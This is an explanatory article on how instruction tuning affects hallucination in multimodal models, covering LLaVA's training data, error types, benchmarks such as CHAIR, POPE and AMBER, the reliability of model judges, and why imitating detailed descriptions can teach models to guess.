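# Instruction tuning to reduce unfaithful answers in large multimodal models

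## How multimodal models are instruction-tuned and what counts as an unfaithful answer

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images or video as input. People use these models to answer questions about images, caption personal photos, read charts and inspect medical scans. Papers call them LMMs, MLLMs, VLMs or LVLMs, more or less interchangeably. An answer is unfaithful if it asserts something that the image or video does not support, which most of the literature calls hallucination. How often models give such answers depends partly on instruction tuning, the training stage in which they learn from examples that each combine an image, an instruction and a target answer. Developers can rewrite these examples to try to reduce unfaithful answers.

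### The parts of a multimodal model

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides these models into a vision encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two, often called the connector. A typical encoder cuts the image into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes the patch and its surroundings. The language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The connector converts the encoder's vectors into a form that the language model can process alongside words.

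LLaVA, the model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, is about the simplest working version. Its encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with captions, and its language model is Vicuna. The connector is a single matrix $W$ that maps the encoder's output $Z_v$ to the vectors $H_v$:

$$H_v = W Z_v$$

The language model receives $H_v$ as if it were extra words at the start or end of the user's first question. It has no other access to the picture, so if the encoder discards a detail, any answer about that detail is a guess.

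Newer models still use the three-part layout. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector is a two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token. The model in the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) keeps visual tokens out of the text sequence, and its language model accesses them through separate attention layers. The timing of visual training has changed more. According to *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), recent models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash learn from images during base training, whereas earlier systems joined an encoder and a language model that had already been trained separately.

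### Two stages and one loss

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the alignment stage, they used 595,000 image-caption pairs from a web collection. They paired each image with a randomly chosen request for a brief description and used the original caption as the target answer. They froze the encoder and the language model and trained only $W$. In the instruction-tuning stage, they trained the language model and $W$ together on 158,000 examples. Because the CLIP encoder stayed frozen in both stages, instruction tuning could teach the language model to use CLIP's output better but could not increase the visual information in that output.

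That limit is looser in newer models. Qwen3-VL's developers also trained only the connector at first, on about 67 billion tokens, but then trained all three parts together on roughly two trillion more before any post-training.

LLaVA's two stages share one objective, the standard loss of language modeling. For a target answer with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, an image $X_v$ and an instruction $X_{\text{instruct}}$, it is

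$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta\left(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}, x_{<i}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the trainable parameters and $x_{<i}$ for the answer tokens before position $i$. Liu and colleagues write the same objective as a product of probabilities to maximize. At each position, the model uses the image, the instruction and the correct answer so far to assign a probability to the next target token. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to make the target tokens more probable. The instruction tokens add nothing to the loss because the model is meant to learn only how to answer. MOSS-VL's developers used the same loss in 2026, on 7.6 million instruction samples.

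The formula measures agreement with the target answer, whether or not that answer is true. If the target mentions a suitcase that is not in the photograph, training makes the suitcase more probable. A low loss also doesn't prove that the model used the image. For example, after the words "an underground parking", the token "area" is easy to predict without the picture. A wrong color affects only one token in a paragraph where most of the other tokens are fine. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, report a related suspicion among researchers that the loss works token by token and does not supervise the answer as a whole.

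Still, instruction tuning raised LLaVA's score from 21.5% to 85.1% on 90 questions about 30 images, measured relative to the answers of a text-only GPT-4 that had descriptions of the images. GPT-4 also judged the answers using descriptions, so the result is good evidence that LLaVA learned to follow instructions but weaker evidence that its answers were faithful to the images.

### LLaVA's instruction data

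In early 2023, Liu and colleagues needed a large number of questions and answers about images, but *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) reports that no strong multimodal model was publicly available to write them. They instead used the text-only version of GPT-4 and gave it text descriptions of the images.

The descriptions came from COCO, a collection of photographs that people had already captioned and marked with labeled boxes around objects. One photograph shows people packing luggage into a black sport utility vehicle (SUV) in an underground garage. For this image, GPT-4 received five captions, among them "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV", and the coordinates of twelve boxes around three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, a bicycle and four cars. It also received a few handwritten examples and an instruction to write as though it were looking at the picture. GPT-4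 used such inputs to produce 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 examples of what Liu and colleagues call complex reasoning. For the garage photograph, the conversation covers the type of vehicle and where it is parked, and the reasoning example is about the challenges the people face.

GPT-4 wrote the detailed description of the garage from captions and bounding boxes, without seeing the photograph. The description puts one backpack "near the left rear wheel", but neither the captions nor the boxes mention a wheel. It also counts two backpacks and two suitcases, as the boxes do. However, the box for the right-hand suitcase lies entirely inside the box for the right-hand backpack and fills about 95% of it, so this is quite possibly one bag that annotators labeled twice. Someone looking at the photograph could probably tell, but GPT-4 could not, and its count became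 a target answer.

In the prompt, Liu and colleagues also told GPT-4 to include only questions with definite answers, either because the content is visible or because one can tell confidently that it is absent. This allows questions whose answer is "no" but excludes those that the image cannot settle. (One of the handwritten examples breaks this rule. The question is whether a skier is doing cross-country or downhill, and the answer is a guess of cross-country, with the caveat that the photo does not settle it.) According to Bai and colleagues, nearly all the examples in instruction datasets of this type affirm what is in the image, and denials and refusals are rare.

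By late 2023, GPT-4V could write instruction data from the image itself. *To See is to Believe* (2023) shows examples of incorrect answers in LLaVA's data, which a text-only model wrote, and uses GPT-4V instead.

Current open models learn from far more data, and much of it was written with access to the image. For example, an earlier Qwen model produced Qwen3-VL's captions by rewriting the original web text with the image as input. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) uses about 46 million image-instruction samples, about 24 million of them from *FineVision* (2025), an open collection that merges more than 200 sources. The older method, in which a language model writes training data from captions, is still in use. In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected spoken video descriptions from people and avoided closed vision models, but a language model still wrote a million of their question-answer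 pairs from machine-generated captions.

### Unfaithful answers about one photograph

The garage photograph can illustrate the main kinds of error. The answers below are invented, and the captions and boxes replace the picture.

| Kind of error | Example of an answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "A motorcycle is parked next to the bicycle." | There is a bicycle but no motorcycle. |
| Attribute | "The SUV is white." | It is black. |
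| Relation | "The bicycle is to the right of the three people." | It is to the left of all of them. |
| Knowledge | "SUV stands for 'small urban van'." | It stands for "sport utility vehicle". |
| Accepted false premise | "It looks like a Labrador", in reply to a question about the breed of the dog by the suitcases | There is no dog, and a faithful answer would point that out. |

The last row depends on the question as much as on the picture. A negative instruction assumes or asks about something that is not true of the image, and the right response is to deny or correct it.

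Papers classify errors differently. Bai and colleagues count a wrong number of people as an attribute error. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) places number and location at the object level, and relations under a broader "scene" level. An "attribute error rate" may therefore cover different mistakes in different papers.

The knowledge error in the table differs from the others because no photograph of a garage could confirm or refute it. Chen and colleagues call a conflict with established world knowledge a factuality error, and a conflict with the visual input a faithfulness error. An answer can contain one error without the other. Bai and colleagues give the example of a model that describes a red banana in a photo as yellow, which is true of most bananas but not of that one. Other cases are harder to classify. When a model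 identified a picture of the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids, Chen and colleagues counted it as a factuality error, since recognizing a landmark takes knowledge, but the answer also misdescribes the picture. Here, "unfaithful" means in conflict with the image.

An answer can be faithful to an image without following the instruction, as when someone asks what type of vehicle is in the garage and the model correctly lists the luggage instead. The terminology can be confusing because research on text-only models often counts a departure from the user's instruction as a faithfulness error, as Bai and colleagues note. Some multimodal tests measure the two separately. GAVIE, which Bai and colleagues describe, has GPT-4 give each answer one score for relevance to the instruction and another for accuracy about the image.

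Declining to answer needs its own category too. The photograph doesn't show where the people are traveling to, so a model asked about that should say it can't tell. Giving the same response when asked what color the SUV is would be a failure, but not an unfaithful answer, because it asserts nothing false. A model that declined every question would therefore never give an unfaithful answer. Leaving objects out of a description also avoids false statements. Bai and colleagues list missing objects as a failure mode, but say that the field has mostly set it aside because human judges mind false statements more than incomplete ones.

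The definition of an unfaithful answer is less clear for inferences. GPT-4 wrote that the people in the garage are "likely preparing for a trip", and one of the captions supports this. It also wrote that they must not let the luggage block the driver's view, which is sensible advice but not something visible in the picture. Whether such a sentence counts as unfaithful depends a good deal on whether the answer presents it as an inference or an observation, and a list of the objects in the image isn't enough to tell which.

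### Three suspected sources

It can be hard to tell where an unfaithful answer comes from. For example, LLaVA was shown a photo of a refrigerator that contained yogurt and, separately, strawberries. When asked whether there was strawberry-flavored yogurt, it answered yes. Liu and colleagues suggested that the model sometimes treats an image as a "bag of patches" and misses how the parts relate.

Faulty or one-sided training data would also explain unfaithful answers. If most examples affirm whatever the question mentions, answering "yes" is usually correct, and Bai and colleagues report that models trained on such data tend to answer "yes". Models can also learn co-occurrence bias from their training data. For example, refrigerators and microwaves often appear together in kitchen photos, so a model may report a microwave when the image shows only a refrigerator.

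Or the cause could be language habits that override the image, as with the yellow banana. "Strawberry yogurt" is a common phrase, and it appeared many times in the language model's training text before the model was given any images. The last possible cause is weak vision. The encoder may not have resolved the labels on the pots, so the language model filled in the missing detail. *VTK-Bench* (2026) argues that hallucinations that look the same can have very different causes, and that widely used benchmarks mostly detect errors without distinguishing their causes.

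The three proposed causes, training data, language habits and weak vision, can overlap, since training data may well create the language habits. Researchers disagree more about whether language habits or weak vision causes more errors when the model answers, and the evidence is mixed. In *NoLan* (2026), the vision encoder could detect whether an object was present in samples where the full model got it wrong, which points to the language side as the cause. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) found that recent models' errors came mainly from false presuppositions in the instruction and from learned associations, and less from limits of perception.

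Both results fit the idea that encoders have improved and language habits are now the bottleneck. But *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) reports the opposite for attributes. In that study, three families of models answered yes/no questions about attributes that objects did not have. The signal from the image explained individual false "yes" answers better than the language prior, which is the model's leaning when it has no real image. The language prior did help predict the rate of false positives for colors, though not for materials. Encoders may now detect reliably that an object is present but much less reliably what it is made of, in which case both explanations could be right for the errors studied.

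## How unfaithful answers are measured

Researchers measure unfaithful answers in two main ways. They ask a model to describe an image and check the description, or they ask it questions whose answers they already know. Both methods require a record of what the image contains, which many tests take from labels people gave to photographs for earlier research.

### False objects in descriptions

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) is older than instruction-tuned multimodal models. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced it in two versions, one per object and one per caption:

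$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{false objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a false object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose a model writes two captions, one that mentions five objects and another that mentions three, and one of the eight objects is not in the picture. Then $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/8, or 12.5%, and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1/2, or 50%. If a paper reports "the CHAIR score" without naming the version, the number could be either one.

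To count false mentions of objects, a program first maps words to COCO's 80 object categories, so that "player" becomes "person", with a rule to stop a hot dog from counting as a dog. It then looks for each object in COCO's labels and in the captions that people wrote for the same image. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both sources, because with only one, the program counted too many true mentions as false. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and people's captions leave out many objects.

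For the garage photograph, CHAIR would detect an invented motorcycle. It would miss an SUV wrongly described as white or a bicycle placed on the wrong side. It would also miss an invented fire extinguisher, because COCO has no category for fire extinguishers.

CHAIR scores also depend heavily on the request. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave five models two requests that mean nearly the same. LLaVA named a false object in 32.7% of its captions when the request was "Generate a short caption of the image", and in 62.7% when it was "Provide a brief description of the given image". The captions from the second request were about 40% longer. InstructBLIP, another early model, stayed below 4% with both requests, but its captions were less than a seventh as long as LLaVA's. Researchers now request much more text. According to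 *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), the standard request is "Please help me describe the image in detail", with a limit of 512 tokens. CHAIR scores are therefore comparable only between models that received the same request and wrote about the same amount.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, added a measure of what a description leaves out. Annotators listed the visible objects in 1,004 images, including background such as the floor, and used 337 object categories in all. For one description, let $R$ be the set of objects it mentions (ignoring words outside AMBER's object list) and $A$ the set of objects that annotators found in the image:

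$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|} \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|}$$

If annotators found ten objects in an image and a description names four of them plus one that isn't there, CHAIR is 20% and coverage is 40%. AMBER also scores descriptions on "Hal", the share of descriptions with at least one false object, and "Cog", the share of mentioned objects that annotators had predicted a model would hallucinate.

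AMBER calculates CHAIR for each description and averages the results, whereas the 2018 formula pools the objects from all descriptions. For the two captions in the example, AMBER's method gives 16.7% if the false object is in the shorter caption and 10% if it is in the longer one. The 2018 formula gives 12.5% in both cases.

Coverage helps explain the other scores. In 2023, GPT-4V had a lower share of false objects among those it mentioned than Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%), but more of its descriptions contained a false object (30.7% against 23.6%). GPT-4V covered 67% of the objects and Qwen-VL 49%, so GPT-4V had more chances to make a mistake. When Wang and colleagues cut descriptions off at different lengths, coverage and errors rose together.

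### Yes/no questions

Li and colleagues considered CHAIR too sensitive to wording and proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). Its questions take the form "Is there a chair in the image?" For each of 500 COCO images, they wrote three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. They chose the absent objects in three ways, which gives three sets of 3,000 questions:

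- **Random:** any COCO object that is not in the image.
- **Popular:** the most common objects in COCO that are not in the image.
- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear together with what is in the image.

For the garage, these might be a giraffe, a chair and a truck. The adversarial set, which tests for co-occurrence bias, is the hardest. InstructBLIP's accuracy was 88.7% on the random set, 81.4% on the popular and 74.4% on the adversarial. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger version that adds images from two other datasets and has 27,000 questions.

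POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects to which the model says yes):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model that answers yes to all 3,000 questions is correct on the 1,500 about objects that are present, so its accuracy and precision are both 50%. Its recall is 100%, because it misses none of those objects. Its F1 is then $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 / 1.5$, or about 67%. A model that always answers no also has 50% accuracy, but its F1 is zero.

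MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in POPE's popular and adversarial sets. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the LRV-Instruction training set, reports 50% accuracy and an F1 of 66% for LLaVA-13B on all three POPE sets. That is no better than a model would score by always answering "yes", but the F1 alone doesn't show this. A POPE score is therefore hard to interpret without the share of "yes" answers.

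The same problem weakens the evidence that POPE is stable. Li and colleagues tested LLaVA with four wordings of the POPE question. The standard deviation of F1 across the wordings was 0.78 points, compared with 3.22 for CHAIR across four captioning requests. But LLaVA answered yes at least 95% of the time with the standard wording, and a model that answers yes that often will have an F1 near 67% whatever the wording.

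AMBER also has about 14,000 yes/no questions about whether objects are present, what attributes they have, and whether they touch each other. Wang and colleagues compute F1 for "no" answers, so a model that always answers "yes" scores zero. LLaVA's F1 was 32.7%, and it answered "no" for only 4.4% of the absent objects.

However, AMBER has the opposite weakness, because a model can score well by always answering "no". That is the right answer to every existence question and, calculating from the published scores, to about two thirds of all questions. A model that always said "no" would have an F1 of about 80%, higher than six of the nine models in the paper. The overall AMBER score is the average of F1 and $1 - \text{CHAIR}$ and leaves out coverage, so a model that also named just one obvious object per image would score about 90 out of 100, roughly level with Qwen-VL in second place.

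Constant answers fail on HallusionBench, by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HallusionBench*. Experts collected 165 images and made 181 edited versions, for example by flipping an image or changing the text in a chart, so that the right answer to a question changes. There are 1,129 yes/no questions. Some of them make sense without a picture, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, and a model answers these with no image, with the original map and with an edited one. Guan and colleagues report accuracy per answer, accuracy per image (all questions about the image must be right) and a stricter score per question:

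$$\text{qAcc} = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly for every version of the image}}{\text{all questions}}$$

GPT-4V scored 31.42% on qAcc, and the other 14 models scored below 16%. Random guessing would score 25% on the questions that come with two images. A model can score lower if it tends to give the same answer for both images, as one would expect when language habits override the image.

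### Open questions and model judges

People don't usually ask a model yes/no questions such as whether there is a chair in their photo. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, also found that the results of such questions sometimes disagreed with a model's detailed descriptions. Their benchmark, MMHal-Bench, instead uses 96 open-ended questions of eight types, covering 12 broad groups of COCO objects. In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA was asked for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle and answered that the rider was a woman, but nobody was riding it.

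With 96 questions, small differences between models could easily be due to chance. If a model gives unfaithful answers to half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Sun and colleagues also chose questions on which the original LLaVA-13B did badly, so LLaVA probably looks worse against other models than it would on new questions.

Researchers often use a language model to grade free-form answers, because matching words against a list isn't enough. In GAVIE (GPT4-Assisted Visual Instruction Evaluation), by Liu, Lin and colleagues, GPT-4 receives the instruction, the model's answer, and captions and coordinates for regions of the image. It gives the answer separate scores from 0 to 10 for accuracy about the image and relevancy to the instruction. On 1,000 test examples, InstructBLIP scored 5.93 for accuracy and 7.34 for relevancy, and LLaVA scored 4.36 and 6.11. GPT-4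 doesn't see the image itself, so it may mark a true detail as false if the captions leave it out.

Liu, Lin and colleagues compared GAVIE with three human experts, who rated answers from six models on a scale from 1 to 4. Like GAVIE, all three experts put the model trained on LRV-Instruction first, InstructBLIP second and MultiModal-GPT last. They agreed less with GAVIE on the middle of the ranking. One expert rated MiniGPT-4 above LLaVA, while GAVIE rated LLaVA higher. Another put InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl and LLaVA within 0.05 points of each other, although GAVIE's accuracy scores for them ranged from 5.93 down to 4.36. GAVIE can probably separate good models from bad ones, but the comparison is weak evidence that small differences in its scores are meaningful, and it doesn't test whether scores for single answers are right.

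Single scores look unstable. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the accuracy score ranged from 0.65 to 2.46 across six models, and it was about 2 or more for five of them. Liu, Lin and colleagues write that each answer nevertheless stayed in the same grade band, such as 6 to 8. But five scores between 6 and 8 cannot have a standard deviation above 1.1, so either some answers changed band or the figure includes differences between questions. Averages are more reliable, because independent noise of 2.4 points shrinks to less than 0.1 over 1,000 questions, but averaging does not remove mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

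Guan and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge and found that its verdicts varied even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. They averaged three runs, and the results for two models barely differed from human marking. But their judging task was easier, since GPT-4 only had to compare an answer with a known "yes" or "no".

### Wrong labels and familiar photographs

A benchmark's labels can also be wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people check the labels for all 500 of POPE's COCO images. Among questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% of the labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% among the "no" questions. COCO's annotators had labeled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had missed people in the background. Some cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear. *Interpreting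 and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) had already corrected some POPE labels, including a plate labeled as a bowl.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions, and retested 17 open models. The table shows five of them, with F1 averaged over the three sets.

| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
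|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3% (7) | 89.8% (16) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) |

In these five cases, models that often answered "yes" fell in the ranking, and those that did so less often rose. This makes sense because most of the wrong labels were "yes", so models scored points for wrongly answering "yes". On the original POPE, only 4.4 points separated the best of the 17 models from the worst, so label errors of this size could easily change the order. On the random set, correcting the labels nearly doubled most models' false positives.

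Even with corrected labels, POPE is no longer difficult for many of the models, which were right about more than 90% of present objects and more than 90% of absent ones. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding harder tests such as DASH-B, which has a similar design but uses absent objects that are harder to rule out.

POPE also covers only COCO's 80 categories, and COCO is a common source of training images for models, including LLaVA. Li and colleagues found that roughly half of what four models invented was among COCO's ten most common objects. A good POPE score may partly reflect familiarity with these photographs and categories. To limit this, Wang and colleagues took AMBER's images from Unsplash, a free photo site, and from a part of COCO without public labels.

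Some researchers train models on questions in the same format as the test. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports POPE accuracy after training on about 160,000 POPE-style questions about COCO images. Higher accuracy after such training shows that the model learned the task, but it's weaker evidence that the model would invent fewer objects elsewhere. The paper also reports a gain on POPE after training only on RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases that identify objects in images, but RefCOCO also uses COCO photographs.

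POPE remains in use. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (September 2026) combines it with a new test on Pascal VOC, an older photo collection with 20 object categories. Each image has one question about an object that is present and three about objects that are absent, so a model that always answered "no" would be 75% accurate.

### Benchmarks from 2026

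More recent benchmarks use human-labeled mistakes from real descriptions. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) gathered about 104,000 sentences for *HalDec-Bench*. Most are descriptions by ten multimodal models, and the rest are text prompts paired with the pictures that five image generators made from them. Annotators marked each sentence as correct, incorrect or unknown, and the benchmark excludes the unknown ones. The errors include invented objects, misread text, and wrong attributes, counts and directions.

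The main purpose of HalDec-Bench is to test detectors, models that judge whether a sentence fits an image. Saito and colleagues score a detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random correct sentence above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The labels also show how often each model makes mistakes:

| Model that wrote the descriptions | Incorrect sentences | Sentences per image | AUROC of the best single detector |
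|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 4.5 | 75.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.6% | 5.0 | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 6.4 | 80.7% |
| Llama-4 (109B) | 14.8% | 7.4 | 83.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (72B) | 19.1% | 6.9 | 86.2% |
| Share Captioner | 26.6% | 8.8 | 85.4% |

GPT-5 wrote about one incorrect sentence for every three or four descriptions, while Share Captioner, from 2023, wrote more than two per description. The gap between GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro is too small to rank them with confidence, since each figure comes from fewer than 2,500 sentences. Label errors also matter more for strong models. Saito and colleagues checked 539 annotated sentences and found that 3% of the labels were wrong, which is almost half of GPT-5's measured error rate. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro date from August and November 2025, and newer models may well do better.

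The last column of the table shows that model judges have the most trouble detecting errors by the strongest models. Even the best detector for Gemini-3-Pro's sentences was not far above guessing. Gemini-3-Pro was the best detector on average, at 79.8%, but scored only 54.2% on its own sentences. Llama-4 and GPT-4o also did poorly on their own output. Detectors favored sentences from the beginning of a description, whether or not they were correct, and often missed wrong counts and directions. An automatic comparison can therefore favor the judge's own model or miss many of the remaining mistakes.

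Collections of model errors also go out of date as models change. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (August 2026), Mickus, Savelli and colleagues tested whether people could write the errors instead. Writers composed 400 deliberately wrong answers to questions about images. Translations, which people checked and corrected, bring the total to 1,600 in Chinese, English, French and Italian. The dataset, SHEEP, also has 18,400 answers from five open models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3.

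Three annotators marked the mistakes in each answer and classified them as inventions, mischaracterizations, misread text, miscounts or other errors. Their instructions were to mark factual claims that the image cannot confirm, but not inferences hedged with a phrase such as "it looks like".

Annotators agreed with each other more on the human-written answers than on the models' answers. Mickus and colleagues also used Gemma 3 as a judge and counted its label as right if at least one annotator had chosen it. By this lenient standard, it was right on 66% of human-written answers and 46% to 57% of randomly chosen model answers, depending on the model. Human-written errors may be somewhat easier to judge, but they were still useful for comparing judges. Across ten judge models and four languages, judges' scores on the human-written answers correlated with their scores on each model's answers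 at 0.71 to 0.92. SHEEP's human-written part can't be used to measure how often models make each kind of error, because the writers chose the mix of errors.

### What yes/no questions and descriptions can each show

Tests of a model's descriptions and tests that use yes/no questions can give opposite results for the same training. Wang and colleagues tested MiniGPT-v2 before and after a training stage that added multimodal instruction data. The share of false objects in its descriptions fell from 35.0% to 32.8%, but its F1 on yes/no questions worsened from 16.6% to 10.8%. Researchers who claim that a method "reduces hallucination" need to specify which kind of test they mean.

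Yes/no questions allow controlled comparisons because every model faces the same claim about the same image. They can show whether a model accepts a false suggestion, and whether it does so more often for common objects or after someone edits the picture. They don't show how often the model would mention the object unprompted. Li and colleagues did find that InstructBLIP's yes/no answers closely matched its captions. None of the 1,303 objects it denied appeared in its captions, and it said yes to all 664 objects that did appear. But InstructBLIP writes very short captions, and the disagreements Sun and colleagues noticed were between yes/no answers and detailed descriptions.

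Descriptions come closer to what a user would read and can show how many false statements a model makes for a given request and length. But each model's description determines which claims are checked, so a model that mentions only what is clear is tested on easier claims than one that mentions more. A lower CHAIR score is good evidence of better perception only if coverage hasn't dropped. If a description omits an object, the model may have failed to recognize it or may have left it out, and a direct question can help tell which.

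Neither kind of test measures general usefulness. In Li and colleagues' tests, MiniGPT-4 beat LLaVA on POPE-style questions about images from A-OKVQA, a question-answering dataset, with an F1 score of 72% to 67%. LLaVA did better on the dataset's own questions, which often need outside knowledge, scoring 51% to MiniGPT-4's 39%.

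## Why imitating detailed answers can teach a model to guess

A model trained on false descriptions may well learn to repeat their mistakes. It can also learn to make false statements by training on true descriptions, if they mention details it can't make out in the image.

### The base-rate argument

Suppose the training data includes many photos of desks, and each description mentions a computer mouse whenever there is one. Mice appear in 60% of the photos, but they are small, and nothing in the encoder's output reveals whether one is there. At the point in a description where a mouse might come up, the photos all look alike to the model, so it has to give a mention of a mouse the same probability $p$ in every one. The average loss at that point is

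$$\ell(p) = -0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when $p = 0.6$. A model that almost never mentioned a mouse, with $p = 0.01$, would have about four times that loss. Training therefore pushes the model to mention a mouse at its base rate, the share of similar images that contain one.

If the model samples from its probabilities, it will mention a mouse in 60% of desk photos, whether or not they show one. The mention will be false in 24% of all desk photos (0.6 × 0.4). If the model always chooses the more likely option, it will mention a mouse every time and be wrong in 40% of the photos.

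These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on the base rate. If 30% of desks had a mouse, a model that sampled its answer would falsely mention one in 21% of photos, but a model that always chose the more likely option would never mention one. Such a model would mostly invent objects that are common in that type of scene, which is the pattern seen in co-occurrence bias.

Real images usually give some clue, and training rarely reaches the exact minimum of the loss, but an experiment on text found much the same behavior. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. Some were unfamiliar, meaning that the original model gave the right answer a low probability. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another,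 half were B and half were C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer each model's predictions came to the mix of answers in its own unfamiliar examples. In a separate experiment on trivia questions with short answers, they replaced the training answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The model then gave that response more often when new questions were less familiar.

### Scoring that favors guesses

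Scoring can also encourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability $c$ earns $c$ points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked score answers this way.

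They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. The expected score for answering is then

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $c > t$. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. A model that is 60% sure there is a mouse on the desk should say so if the threshold is 0.5 and leave it out if the threshold is 0.75.

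Kang and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers, fit this argument. They gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. As questions became less familiar, the model increasingly guessed at random if abstaining also lost it 3 points, but increasingly abstained if there was no penalty for doing so.

Kalai and colleagues developed their argument for language models, and all their examples are text questions. When describing an image, a model can abstain most naturally by leaving a detail out. CHAIR doesn't penalize the omission, but the training loss does whenever the target answer includes the detail.

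### Descriptions from a stronger model

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, suggested early on that a multimodal model "*learns* to hallucinate" when enough of its training data describes details too fine to see at its input resolution.

In *HallE-Control*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that LLaVA-7B named an object that wasn't in the image in 72% of its detailed descriptions after training on 80,000 instruction examples, and in 82% after training on 158,000. They tested only 100 images, and the descriptions also grew from 92 to 110 words, so this is weak evidence by itself. When they inspected the training data, they found that GPT-4 had taken the objects from COCO's labels, as instructed, rather than inventing them. Some of these objects are so small or well hidden that people have trouble finding them.

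*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. It uses the term supervision-perception mismatch for training a model on details that its own vision cannot reliably detect. In the paper's example, a stronger model describes a living room and correctly mentions a mouse near a laptop and a floor lamp in the background. A weaker model trained on such descriptions invents other details, including a mirror above the fireplace and a blue wall, rather than copying these objects.

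For the experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B described random images from LLaVA's training set, and Chen, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,500 to 10,000 of the descriptions. Qwen3-VL has an F1 of 88.9% on POPE and LLaVA-1.5 had 85.9%. After fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 scored below its original level, and the more descriptions it trained on, the lower it scored. AMBER's scores for false objects also worsened. The table compares the original model with versions trained on 10,000 samples:

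| Source of the training descriptions | CHAIR | Hal (descriptions with a false object) | Cog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.6% | 31.2% | 3.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 itself | 7.5% | 30.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.2% | 62.7% | 6.1% |

The middle row shows that further training on descriptions isn't harmful in itself. But it doesn't show whether the harm comes from invisible details or from a change of style, because LLaVA's own descriptions already match its usual length and style.

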